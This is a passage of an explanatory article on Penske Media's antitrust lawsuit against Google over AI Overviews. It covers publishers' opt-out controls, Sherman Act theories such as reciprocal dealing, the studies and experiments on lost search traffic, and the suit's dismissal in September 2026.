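# Penske Media's Lawsuit Against Google over AI Overviews and Lost Publisher Traffic

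## Penske, Google Search and the law before the suit

*Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC* was an antitrust lawsuit about AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above the ordinary links in search results. Penske Media, the American publisher of Rolling Stone, Variety, Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter, and 14 of its subsidiaries filed it in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 12 September 2025. Their sites draw more than 120 million visitors a month in the United States, and much of what they publish is free because advertising, commissions on readers' purchases and subscriptions pay for it. Penske accused Google of using its monopoly over search to make publishers supply articles for AI answers, which gave readers less reason to visit the publishers' sites.

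The Axios article *Penske Media sues Google over AI summaries* described the suit as the first time a major American publisher had taken Google to court over AI search. José Castañeda, a Google spokesperson, called the claims meritless and told Axios that AI Overviews send traffic to a wider range of sites. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case on 30 September 2026, before any court had tested Penske's account of the facts.

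According to Penske Media's *Complaint* (2025), the company's three kinds of income, from advertising, affiliate commissions and subscriptions, all depend on people opening its pages. Advertisers mostly pay by the impression, meaning one showing of one ad to one visitor. Publishers earn affiliate commissions when readers buy through links in their articles, such as the Amazon and Best Buy links in Rolling Stone's July 2025 review of wireless earbuds. Nine of Penske's titles also charge for some of their articles, and people tend to read a few free ones before they subscribe. Nearly 800 employees work on the publishing side, and Google had indexed 6.7 million of the company's web addresses.

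Google supplied almost all of Penske's search referral traffic (visits by people who clicked a search result) and roughly half of its total traffic. Penske argued that visitors from social media could not replace those lost from Google, because people who arrive from a search are already looking for something specific. It said that it was already losing search traffic and that its affiliate revenue had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

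### From a web page to a reader

A new article reaches Google's users in four steps. First, Google's crawling program, Googlebot, follows links from pages it has already visited, finds the article and collects its text, headings, images and links. Second, Google stores a copy in its index, a database that also records the address the copy came from. Third, when someone types a query, Google searches the index rather than the live web, ranks the pages by relevance and shows each one as a link with a short preview. Fourth, the user clicks a link. The publisher's page and its ads load only after that click.

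Penske gave the example of a search for "The Real Ozzy Osbourne". The top ordinary result was an article that Rolling Stone's Kory Grow published on 23 July 2025, the day after Osbourne's death, drawing on more than 20 interviews with the singer. The article is free to read, and Rolling Stone earns money from the ads beside it only if readers visit the page.

Google and the publisher exchange no money in this arrangement. The publisher lets Google copy its pages and gets visitors in return, while Google earns money from the ads on its results page. In a 2020 blog post that Penske Media quoted, Google called this a "fundamental fair exchange between Google and the web". Google crawls and indexes a site unless the site's owner blocks it. Much of the later legal argument was about what a publisher had agreed to by not blocking Google.

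Google answered some queries on its own results page well before it used AI to do so. In 2012 it introduced the Knowledge Panel, a box of facts beside the results. By 2014 it was using the name "featured snippet" for a web page excerpt displayed as an answer, and in 2015 it added "People Also Ask", a list of related questions that expand to show excerpts. Penske objected to these features too. In its complaint, Penske presented AI Overviews as the second and more damaging phase of a single strategy, in which Google had moved from linking to other people's articles to publishing their contents.

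### How Google makes an AI Overview

An AI Overview adds a language model to the end of the search process. The model generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, based on patterns in the very large body of writing it was trained on. Google uses a version of its Gemini model adapted for search.

According to Penske Media, when a user enters a query, Google searches its index for relevant pages and copies material from them. It feeds that material and the query to a language model, which generates an answer in ordinary prose. Google then places the answer at the top of the results page. The model bases its answer on the retrieved documents, a technique engineers call grounding or retrieval-augmented generation.

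A publisher's article can therefore contribute to an AI Overview in two ways. Google may have used it months earlier to train the model, or may retrieve it at the moment of the query, for grounding. An Overview of this morning's news has to rely on grounding because the model was trained before the events happened, and grounding draws on the same index that Google built for ordinary search.

AI Overviews vary in how visibly they show their sources. In one of Penske's screenshots, an Overview paraphrased the top ordinary result, an article from the fashion daily WWD, and showed no link to it until the user expanded the box. Google disputes that sources are generally hidden this way. In its June 2026 announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google described the links in these features as prominent and said it had added more of them inside the answers.

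Google first released what became AI Overviews in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience. In March 2024 it began testing the feature on a small share of US searches by people who had not opted in. On 14 May 2024 it renamed the product AI Overviews and launched it for everyone in the United States. Google introduced AI Mode, which gives an AI answer without an ordinary results page, as an experiment in March 2025 and opened it to all US users that May. According to Google, by June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion.

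### What a publisher could refuse

Penske wanted to keep its place in Google's ordinary search results but stay out of the AI answers. When Penske sued, Google offered publishers three relevant controls, but none of them did exactly that.

The bluntest tool was robots.txt, a file where a website states which automated programs may read it. A publisher that blocks Googlebot there keeps its articles out of AI Overviews, but also disappears from Google's search results. A company that gets half its visitors from Google can hardly do that.

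The "nosnippet" tag is a narrower control, an instruction in a page's code that tells Google not to show excerpts. It keeps the page out of featured snippets, and Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its snippet controls also apply to AI Overviews. But the tag also removes the preview under the publisher's ordinary link, leaving only a headline below a full answer drawn from other sources. Penske Media alleged that publishers who used the tag lost even more visits than those who allowed excerpts. Still, by Google's description, publishers could stay out of AI Overviews without leaving search, so Penske overstated its position when it wrote elsewhere in the complaint that its only option was to opt out of Google search entirely.

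The third control, Google-Extended, dates from September 2023. A publisher adds it to robots.txt to refuse some AI uses of its pages, chiefly in Google's chatbot and in the models Google offers to developers. It did not cover Google Search, so a site could use it without losing its search listing, but AI Overviews could still use the site's pages.

Google had considered giving publishers finer control. Penske quoted internal documents from April 2024, made public in the government's antitrust case against Google, in which staff discussed how much choice to give publishers. They drew a "hard red line" at letting sites refuse grounding, which they described as "evolving into a space for monetization". These are fragments chosen by a plaintiff, but they suggest that Google withheld the control for commercial reasons, and not only because it was difficult to build.

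Google introduced the control in 2026 after pressure from Britain. While the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was consulting on new rules for search, Google said it was exploring a specific opt-out for AI features. On 3 June 2026 the authority imposed its first binding conduct requirement on Google under a 2024 digital markets law. PPC Land reported in *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) that Google launched the opt-out the same day, as a switch in Search Console, its free dashboard for site owners. Some British sites got it first. Every website worldwide had it by 31 August, according to a Google notice that Schwartz quoted in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026).

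A site that opts out through Google's *Search generative AI control* no longer appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode, even as a link, and Google stops using its pages to ground answers there. Google states on the control's help page that it does not use this choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search, which removes the worst feature of the old choices. The page also explains that sites are still included by default, and that other sites' content will remain in the answers and "may appear similar to yours". The control does not cover training, for which Google refers site owners to Google-Extended.

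Google's help page presents Google-Extended as the way for publishers to limit training of the models behind Search's AI features. But Penske's complaint says Google confirmed in the government's case that Search trains its own AI models on a publisher's pages even where the publisher has set Google-Extended. The two accounts conflict unless Google widened what the setting covers in the meantime.

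Using the switch means giving up traffic from Google's AI features, and for months publishers had little means of estimating how much they would lose. Southern, in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data To Use It* (2026), pointed out in June that Google was not telling sites how many clicks those features sent them. The worldwide release in August came with counts of appearances but not clicks, which Google added on 1 December, as Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026). NewzDash, a firm that sells visibility tracking to news publishers, also found Google placing its "Top Stories" rows inside AI Overviews on trending American news searches. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* concluded that opting out of AI Overviews could mean leaving Top Stories too.

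Penske had anticipated an opt-out of this kind. It argued in its complaint that publishers would hesitate to use one because Google displays the AI answer so far ahead of the ordinary links. The argument has some force, because even after a publisher opts out and regains control over its articles, an AI answer built from competitors' articles can still appear at the top of the page and satisfy the reader.

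### The Sherman Act and the motion to dismiss

Penske sued mainly under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation requires at least two parties, although an agreement that one side forced on the other can count. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others by their actual effect on competition, a test called the rule of reason.

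Section 2 prohibits monopolizing a market or attempting to monopolize one, and it applies to a single firm acting alone. A violation requires both monopoly power in a definable market and conduct that shuts out rivals by means other than competing better. Being a monopolist is not in itself an offence, so a company that wins nearly all the customers with a better product may keep them and charge them a high price. Much of the effort in antitrust cases therefore goes into defining the market and deciding whether a given practice is exclusion or just a good product.

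A private company can bring such a suit under a companion statute, the Clayton Act, but it needs antitrust standing. Its injury must be the kind antitrust law exists to prevent, and it must be closely enough connected to the harm to competition. A business that loses money because a stronger rival improved its product has no antitrust claim, even though its loss is real.

The original complaint had six counts. The section 1 count alleged reciprocal dealing, or refusing to supply one thing unless the customer supplies something else in return. The four section 2 counts also alleged reciprocal dealing, along with the use of one monopoly to gain an advantage in another market, unlawful monopolization, and attempted monopolization. The sixth count was unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that someone unfairly kept a benefit at another's expense. Penske later added a claim of tying, or supplying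 one product only to customers who also take a separate one.

Google responded with a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case because the alleged conduct, even if it occurred, broke no law. The judge decides the motion from the written pleadings, without hearing witnesses. According to Penske Media's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), which cites earlier decisions, the court must accept properly pleaded facts as true, read them in the light most favourable to the plaintiff and draw reasonable inferences in its favour. The memorandum adds that the claim must then be plausible, and that antitrust plaintiffs face no stricter test than others.

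This generosity applies to factual allegations but not to legal conclusions. If Penske alleged that AI Overviews had reduced clicks to its sites, Judge Mehta had to assume that they had, but he did not have to accept that Google's terms were coercive in the legal sense just because Penske called them that. Google also urged him to apply common sense, citing *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. Penske agreed that he should, but argued that common sense favoured its side, given how much the judge already knew about Google's search engine.

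### The government's search case

Mehta knew it from *United States v. Google*, which he had also heard. The Justice Department and a group of states filed that suit on 20 October 2020, and a second group led by Colorado filed its own in December, according to a court document published by the Department of Justice (2025). Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

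Penske Media quoted the ruling at length. Mehta found that Google handled 89.2% of general search queries in the United States, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, the nearest competitor, had 5.5%. Mehta held that Google had protected its share illegally through contracts with the browser makers Apple and Mozilla, phone manufacturers including Samsung, and the big American wireless carriers. He held that these contracts were exclusive and harmed competition. Google paid $26.3 billion under them in 2021. Mehta also found that Google had used its power to overcharge for the text ads that appear with search results.

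This gave Penske a large advantage, because a section 2 plaintiff normally has to prove monopoly power, often at enormous expense, and the same judge had already found that Google had it. But the conduct he condemned involved Google's dealings with the companies that put its search box in front of users. He had not found that Google broke the law in its treatment of the websites it searches.

The gap became important on 2 September 2025, when Mehta ruled on remedies. The government had asked him to make Google give publishers more precise control over which uses of their content they could refuse. In passages that Penske reproduced, he wrote sympathetically that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place". They might want to keep their work out of AI Overviews unless Google paid for it, but the only sure method was to block Google's crawler, and they could then lose their place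 in search. He called falling traffic an increasingly existential problem for them.

He then refused the remedy because the parties had not developed a factual record on publisher control, and "there can be no cure without evidence to support it." He also found that the remedy did not fit the violation, which arose from Google's contracts with distributors and did not directly involve publishers.

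Penske sued ten days later. Its complaint called the dilemma described in Mehta's opinion "paradigmatic coercion". A new lawsuit could in principle answer both of Mehta's objections, since a new plaintiff can build its own record and allege a violation that publishers themselves suffered. But before Penske could build that record, it had to persuade Mehta that the conduct it described was a violation.

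### Timeline

- **12 September 2025:** Penske files its complaint.
- **6 November 2025:** Google files its first motion to dismiss, a date recorded in The Fashion Law's *Penske Media Corporation v. Google LLC*.
- **By 4 December 2025:** Penske files an amended complaint that adds the tying claim. The news service MLex reported it that day in *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025).
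- **By 13 January 2026:** Google moves to dismiss the amended complaint. Law360, on its case page *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*, summarized the defence as a lawful refusal to deal on Penske's preferred terms.
- **12 February 2026:** Penske files its opposition to that motion.
- **30 September 2026:** Mehta dismisses the case, as Bryant reported in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (2026). In the same ruling he dismissed a similar suit by the education company Chegg, and wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", in words that Abu-Fadel quoted from Reuters in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (2026).

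## The traffic and revenue Penske said it lost

Penske Media gave only two figures of its own to show that AI Overviews had reduced its traffic and revenue. It said the share of Google searches showing an AI Overview, among those that returned a link to a Penske site, had risen to about 20% between late 2024 and early 2025 and would probably keep rising. It also said its affiliate revenue had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024, which it blamed on a drop in referrals from Google Search. Penske reported "significant declines" in clicks from Google since the rollout began, along with falling search impressions and referral traffic, but gave no figures for these.

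Penske did not say when its affiliate revenue peaked or how much money was involved. It gave no count of lost visits for any period and no figure for lost advertising or subscriptions. It also did not break down its losses by title, although Rolling Stone, with its product reviews and 87 million page views a month, probably depends on Google differently from a trade publication like Sourcing Journal. A plaintiff does not have to prove its losses in a complaint, and a private company has good reasons to keep such figures to itself. But without the date of the peak, nobody outside Penske can tell how much of the decline came after Google launched AI Overviews.

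The fall in search impressions is also puzzling. A search impression is normally one appearance of a site's link on a results page. An AI Overview pushes the link down the page without removing it, so it should reduce clicks per impression more than the number of impressions. If Penske's links appeared less often, people may have been searching less for the subjects it covers, or Google may have been ranking its pages lower.

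### From a click to a commission

Rolling Stone can earn money in several ways from one visit to its earbuds review. A reader who arrives from a search sees the ads, may buy a pair through the review's links, and may go on to the magazine's latest articles, which carry more ads. If an AI Overview names the recommended earbuds instead, the reader can go straight to a shop, and Rolling Stone earns nothing for testing them.

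But revenue doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate as traffic. Advertising income roughly follows the number of visits, while commissions come only from readers who buy something. A 10% drop in visits would reduce Penske's commissions by more than 10% if the people ready to buy were the ones who stopped coming, and by less if they still clicked through to read the whole review.

### How much could AI Overviews explain by the end of 2024?

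Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not show them to people who weren't signed in to a Google account until August. According to Penske, the share of its searches that showed AI Overviews rose to 20% only in late 2024 and early 2025. Its affiliate figure stops at the end of 2024, so AI Overviews probably appeared on well under a fifth of the relevant searches for most of the time they could have affected that figure.

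A simple calculation, purely as an illustration, gives a sense of scale. Imagine 1,000 searches that return a Penske link and would bring 100 clicks if there were no AI Overviews, spread evenly across the searches. Google shows an Overview on 200 of them, which would otherwise have brought 20 clicks. Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company whose research Penske cited, estimated that an Overview cuts clicks on the top result by 34.5%. Those 20 clicks become about 13, and the total drops from 100 to roughly 93:

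0.20 × 0.345 = 0.069, or a fall of 6.9%.

The true figure could be higher if the searches with Overviews used to bring more than their share of clicks, or if Overviews deterred more people than Ahrefs estimated. It could be lower if those searches were mostly quick factual questions, for which few people clicked on a result even before Overviews. Ahrefs measured only the top result, and Penske's links often rank further down. Some readers will also have reached Penske through the source links inside the Overviews.

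None of these adjustments easily raises the estimated decline from 6.9% to a third. If clicks were spread evenly across searches and Overviews eliminated every click where they appeared, total clicks would fall by 20%. If Ahrefs's estimate of the effect is right, Google would have had to show Overviews on about 97% of Penske's searches to cause a one-third decline.

The available evidence suggests that Penske's shopping articles did not have far more Overviews than its other pages. Digiday, a trade publication covering media and marketing, reported an analysis by Visibility Labs that found Overviews on only 2.1% of shopping queries in November 2025, almost a year after the period Penske described. The share rose to 14% by March 2026. Overviews may have been more common on searches leading to Penske's affiliate articles, because a search for the best earbuds is partly research and partly shopping.

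AI Overviews therefore probably caused only a small part of the affiliate decline that Penske reported. Penske attributed the loss to "decreased referrals from Google Search" in general, which is compatible with this. It could also have blamed featured snippets for some of the earlier losses, but it gave no numbers separating the causes.

### Google's other changes in 2024

Google was also demoting many publishers' shopping pages in 2024, for reasons unrelated to AI. In March it announced a policy against "site reputation abuse", in which a trusted website hosts another company's content so that the content ranks higher in search. Coupon pages on newspaper sites were a common example. Google began enforcing the policy in May, the same month it launched AI Overviews.

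Barry Adams, a search consultant for news publishers, said Google penalized hundreds of voucher-code sections in that first round (Tobitt, 2024, *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue*). Carly Steven, head of search at Mail Online, said it had "effectively turned off a very significant revenue stream for a lot of publishers".

Google tightened the rule on 19 November 2024, ten days before Black Friday. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explained that the company had reviewed arrangements in which publishers were partly involved in producing the content, including licensing deals and partial ownership. Under the new wording, that involvement no longer protected the publisher. The sections that lost rankings included Forbes Advisor, CNN Underscored and the Wall Street Journal's Buy Side. Adams told Tobitt that Google had also penalized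 reviews written by publishers' own staff.

EMARKETER's *Google updates rules on product-review site rankings in search* reported that traffic to CNN Underscored and Buy Side was down more than 25% in January 2025 from a year earlier, and attributed the drop to the rule change. Other shopping sections had fallen before November. The search analysis site GSQi recorded steep drops for AP News's Buyline in July and for Fortune Recommends in October, when Fortune Recommends lost 67% of its search visibility.

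None of these accounts names a Penske title, and some publishers did well. *Deal or no deal?*, an analysis of November 2024 to February 2025 by the search-data vendor News Dashboard, found that New York Magazine's The Strategist led its group of publishers and that the New York Times's Wirecutter recovered quickly from a brief dip. These accounts don't justify assuming that Google penalized Penske.

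But Penske had a lot to lose from a change in rankings. In February 2024 HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, complained that Rolling Stone was among the big publishers at the top of Google's results for air purifiers for pet hair and for cooling sheets. HouseFresh competed for the same readers, so it was hardly neutral, but its example shows that Rolling Stone drew search traffic on subjects far from music. Penske's shopping business also went well beyond Rolling Stone. A speaker's biography published by Affiliate Summit, an industry conference, described an e-commerce operation across more than 13 Penske brands, including the shopping site SPY.com. The complaint's long description of the company's titles omits SPY.com.

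If ranking changes caused the affiliate decline, Penske would be right that it came from Google, but the cause would be a policy Penske had not sued over. That policy has separately drawn regulators' attention, and Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced softer enforcement in Europe after discussions with the European Commission.

Slower trends also affected publishers' traffic. Business Insider's traffic from ordinary search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. About two-thirds of that period came before AI Overviews launched. The same article describes research linking chatbot use to fewer web searches. Someone who asks ChatGPT which earbuds to buy, for example, may never see a Google results page.

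Publishers gave conflicting accounts of the first year of AI Overviews. Three media executives told Digiday in early 2025 that they had noticed no change from the feature, and Digiday also reported that Google's overall referrals to publishers had risen in 2024. A few months later, staff at three publishers told Digiday that their search referrals had fallen by 30–50% since May 2024. These companies are too few to settle the question, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that one publisher's experience matches another's.

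### The studies Penske cited

Penske had stronger support for its broader claim that people click less when they see an AI Overview. It relied on outside research, though some of the studies measured something narrower than Penske suggested.

The best of these studies came from the Pew Research Center, which analyzed browsing data that 900 American adults had agreed to share. PPC Land reported that the data included 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that people stopped browsing altogether after just over a quarter of pages with summaries, compared with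 16% of pages without them.

Pew observed what people did and did not rely on data chosen by publishers. But Google decides which searches get an AI summary, and those searches differ from the rest. Someone who wants to know the year Ozzy Osbourne was born may not click on anything, with or without a summary. Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates could therefore come from differences in what people searched for.

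*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) addressed part of this problem. It analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults, apparently the same panel, using a regression that controlled for the searcher and the type of query. AI Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks. The type of query is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, though a regression can only adjust for differences that the researchers measured.

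Ahrefs compared click rates for the top result before and after Google introduced Overviews, using keywords that had come to trigger them and informational keywords that had not. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are quietly draining clicks from top sites*, the click rate on keywords with Overviews fell from 7.3% to 2.6%, a drop of 64%. Ahrefs attributed only part of that drop to Overviews. It used the decline on the other keywords to forecast what the rate would have been without Overviews, and the actual rate was 34.5% below the forecast.

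Based on those figures, click rates on comparable searches without Overviews had fallen by roughly 45%, so something other than Overviews was reducing clicks on a large scale. The 34.5% estimate also assumes that the two groups of keywords would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which Ahrefs could not verify. Penske wrote that Overviews reduced clicks on the top result "by as much as 34.5%", but Ahrefs had reported that figure as an average.

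Penske's weakest use of a source was its statement that many publishers were losing 10–25% of their click-through traffic year over year. It cited Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*, which reported on two sets of data. One came from Digital Content Next, an American trade group that surveyed 19 of its member companies over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Most of their sites had lost 1–25% of their Google search traffic compared with a year earlier. The median decline was 10% overall, 7% for news brands and 14% for the others.

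The "10 to 25 percent" figure came from the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, and described declines in click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click. If a site's links appear more often, its traffic can fall by less than its click-through rate. One car publisher in the British evidence had 7% more search visibility but 25% less traffic to its top-ranked articles. In another example, the click-through rate for an article about getting rid of an insect fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year, although the article stayed on the first page of results.

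These cases are striking, but the British association chose them for a submission asking regulators to act against Google. The American survey has a similar weakness, since Tobitt (2025) noted in *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* that Digital Content Next did not identify the participating companies. Neither group compared its members with similar sites that Overviews had not affected, so their figures show that traffic fell but not why.

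Penske also quoted Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which had seen Google's referrals to its news customers "clearly declining since February 2025". Penske wrote that the drop coincided with the broad US rollout of AI Mode. But Google first released AI Mode in March, as an experiment, so it cannot have started a decline that began in February. The growth of AI Overviews fits the timing better, although Cloudflare's data covered customers on three continents and could not isolate a single cause.

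### What a randomized experiment found

Better evidence became available after Penske sued. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment in January and February 2026 with 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for up to two weeks. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group of 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 were sent to AI Mode for all searches.

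Random assignment addresses the main weakness in Pew's data. The extension detected when Google would have shown an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, in about 42% of the 70,132 searches in the first two groups. On those searches, people who saw the Overview averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, counting clicks from anywhere on the results page, and people who did not see it averaged 0.61. Overviews therefore cut these clicks by about 38%.

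Overviews also raised the share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site from 54% to 72%. On searches where Google would not have shown an Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the extension had no other effect. Half of those searches also ended without a click. Bain's finding that 60% of searches end without a click to another website, which Penske also cited, is therefore little evidence of the effect of AI Overviews unless one knows the rate before they existed.

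More than 80% of Overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and removing those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Removing Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. Agarwal and Sen cautioned that Google does not place Overviews at random, so differences in the types of query may explain some of this contrast. The top three ordinary results lost the most clicks, which would matter to a publisher whose articles often rank first.

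The experiment covered only paid volunteers on desktop computers, and people may behave differently on phones. It measured clicks to all outside websites, with no separate estimate for entertainment news or product reviews. The AI Mode group clicked much less on publishers' links, but many of its members dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the researchers treated that result as exploratory. PPC Land reported that a revision in June raised the estimated reduction from Overviews slightly, to 39.8%.

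Other research also suggests that AI search features reduce traffic to websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) lists a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, titled *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience*. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the corresponding articles in other languages, which the American launch of AI Overviews presumably did not affect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that they estimated a fall of about 15%. Wikipedia consists almost entirely of factual material that an Overview can easily replace, and events that affected only English-language traffic could distort the comparison. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also noted that another study had found a positive effect on Reddit.

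The experiment allows the earlier illustration to be updated for 2026. With Overviews on 42% of searches, the average click rates that Agarwal and Sen measured imply that total clicks to outside websites were about 15.5% lower than they would have been without Overviews. If Penske's searches resembled those in the experiment, its percentage loss of visits would by then have been more than twice the 6.9% calculated for early 2025.

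Publishers' traffic data fit this later timing. Neowin reported that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across sites tracked by Chartbeat, an audience-measurement company. The drop was 22% for publishers with more than 100,000 page views a day, a threshold Rolling Stone and Variety easily exceed. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views, so they replaced very little of the lost traffic.

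Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported a similar fall using data from the web-data company Similarweb, with US visits from ordinary search results dropping from more than 2.3 billion in July 2024 to 1.8 billion in June 2025. Starting in July 2024 makes the fall look larger, however, because the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race that month will have sent unusual numbers of people looking for news.

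It is less clear whether each Overview now deters more people from clicking than before. When Ahrefs repeated its study with data from December 2025, its estimate of the reduction in clicks for the top result rose from 34.5% to 58%. PPC Land reported that the new estimate compared a forecast click rate of 3.7% with an actual rate of 1.6%. But AdExchanger, a trade publication on advertising technology, cited figures from Semrush, another search-marketing company, in which the share of searches ending without a click on keywords with Overviews fell from more than 45% to 38% during 2025. The two companies measured different things, and Google was changing which queries got an Overview, so both could be right. Agarwal and Sen's result of 38–40% is the safer figure to use.

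### Google's answer

Google's main public reply came in August 2025, in a blog post by Liz Reid, its head of Search. Reid wrote that the volume of clicks from ordinary search results was "relatively stable" and that the quality of clicks was increasing. She counted a click as higher quality if the visitor stayed on the site instead of going straight back to Google. In a line quoted by Digiday, she wrote that outside reports "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic".

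Penske Media objected that Reid had published no statistics to support these statements. It also pointed to a May 2025 interview in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could not identify any public data showing that AI Overviews and AI Mode sent websites more traffic than the old results page. Google later gave site owners click counts, but these do not measure how many people would have visited if Google had shown no AI answer.

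Reid's statement about total clicks could be true even if Penske was losing readers. The total covers the whole web, so visits could move from magazines to forums and video sites without changing it. The number of searches could also grow enough to offset fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that Overviews made people search more, but use of Google could have grown for other reasons.

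Google's claim about click quality is easier to test. If Overviews mainly removed hasty visits by people who wanted one fact, the remaining visits should have been longer, and fewer people should have left immediately. Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket that they found no difference in click quality between people who saw Overviews and people who did not, which they described as "seemingly contradicting" Google's claim. Their experiment did not measure purchases or subscriptions, so the remaining clicks could still have been worth more to a publisher.

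Penske also cited Google's own statements. In July 2023 Marc Najork, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote in a presentation that "Direct answers reduce search referral traffic", mostly for informational queries. The statement was general and predated AI Overviews, but the later experiment supports it. Penske also cited a September 2025 court filing in which Google wrote that "the open web is already in rapid decline". This is weaker evidence, because the filing came from a separate case about advertising technology and Google said it had meant display advertising on the open web. Penske replied that such advertising depends on traffic to the same websites.

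Judge Mehta dismissed the case without deciding how many readers Penske had lost or how much of the loss came from AI Overviews, because on a motion to dismiss he had to accept the alleged losses as true. Answering those questions would have required Penske's monthly search and affiliate records, and ideally Google's data on the same searches with and without an Overview. The case ended before either company had to prove its account.

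## The claim that Google forced publishers to trade content for traffic

Penske Media's main legal claim was that Google would list its articles in search only if Google could also use them, free of charge, in AI answers and other features. Penske called this reciprocal dealing and pleaded it under both section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, and section 2, which covers a monopolist acting alone.

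Suppose that only one railway connects a valley with the nearest city. The railway will carry a dairy farm's milk to the city only if the farm also gives it free milk for its station cafés. Other cafés pay the farm for milk, and the railway would have to pay too if the farm had another way to reach the city. The farm has no other way, so it accepts. Some of the farm's old customers now drink their milk at the station, and rival cafés struggle to match the station cafés' prices because they still have to pay for milk.

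This is reciprocal dealing because the railway and the farm each supply something to the other. In tying, the customer would receive both products, as would happen if the railway also made the farm buy milk churns from it. Courts often treat the two practices alike because in both, a company uses its control of one product to gain business in another that it might not have won on price or quality.

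### What Google supplied and what it took

Penske Media described a search engine as trading with users, advertisers and publishers at once, and said that in its trade with publishers, the search engine sells referral traffic. Penske put the words "sells" and "pay" in quotation marks when explaining the idea, because no money changes hands.

Penske alleged that Google took publishers' content for three purposes besides listing it: republishing excerpts in features such as featured snippets, training AI models, and retrieving articles to ground AI answers. According to Penske, each use had its own market, and Google's power over traffic let it pay nothing in any of them. Googlebot collected pages for all of these purposes, and no setting let a publisher refuse all three while keeping an ordinary listing.

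Penske needed these markets to be separate from search because reciprocal dealing involves two transactions. If summarizing pages is part of what a modern search engine does, Google and the publisher have made one exchange, and Google has changed its terms. Antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist set tough terms for a single product. But if permission to use an article in AI answers is a different product with its own buyers, Google's demand to get it free looks more like reciprocal dealing.

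Penske had good evidence that such buyers existed. The Association of American Publishers had identified more than 50 AI licensing deals for written works. The New York Times had licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training, and Bloomberg had reported that Google itself was discussing licences with news publishers.

Penske cited the different terms of these deals as evidence that the three uses were distinct. Perplexity, an AI search company, had offered publishers a share of revenue when its answers cited them, which suits uses that occur one query at a time. Other companies had paid flat fees for training. When the Washington Post announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2025, it described summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT but did not mention training. Penske inferred that the newspaper had sold some uses and withheld another, although an announcement can omit contract terms.

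Penske also cited a new technical standard, RSL, which lets publishers set machine-readable prices in robots.txt, either for each crawl or for each time a model uses a page to answer someone. TechCrunch had reported its launch only two days before Penske sued, so the standard was better evidence that publishers hoped to charge for these uses than that anyone was paying for them.

This evidence supports two markets better than three. Training is separate because a company does it in advance and often pays a lump sum. But Penske said per-query payments suit both republishing and grounding, and it read the Washington Post's deal as covering both. Penske offered little evidence that anyone bought one without the other.

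Google objected that the supposed markets overlapped because a publisher can license the same article for several uses. Penske Media answered in its February 2026 brief that permission for one use gives no right to another. That is surely correct as a description of licensing. For example, a photographer who lets a newspaper print a picture has not agreed to have it printed on a mug. Penske added that its claim would work equally well if the judge combined the three uses into a single market for AI content, so the weak boundary between republishing and grounding mattered less.

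### Can anyone buy search traffic?

Penske also had to define a market for what Google supplied, and chose search referral traffic in the United States. It argued that neither social media nor direct visits were an adequate substitute, since readers can type in a site's address only if they already know the site.

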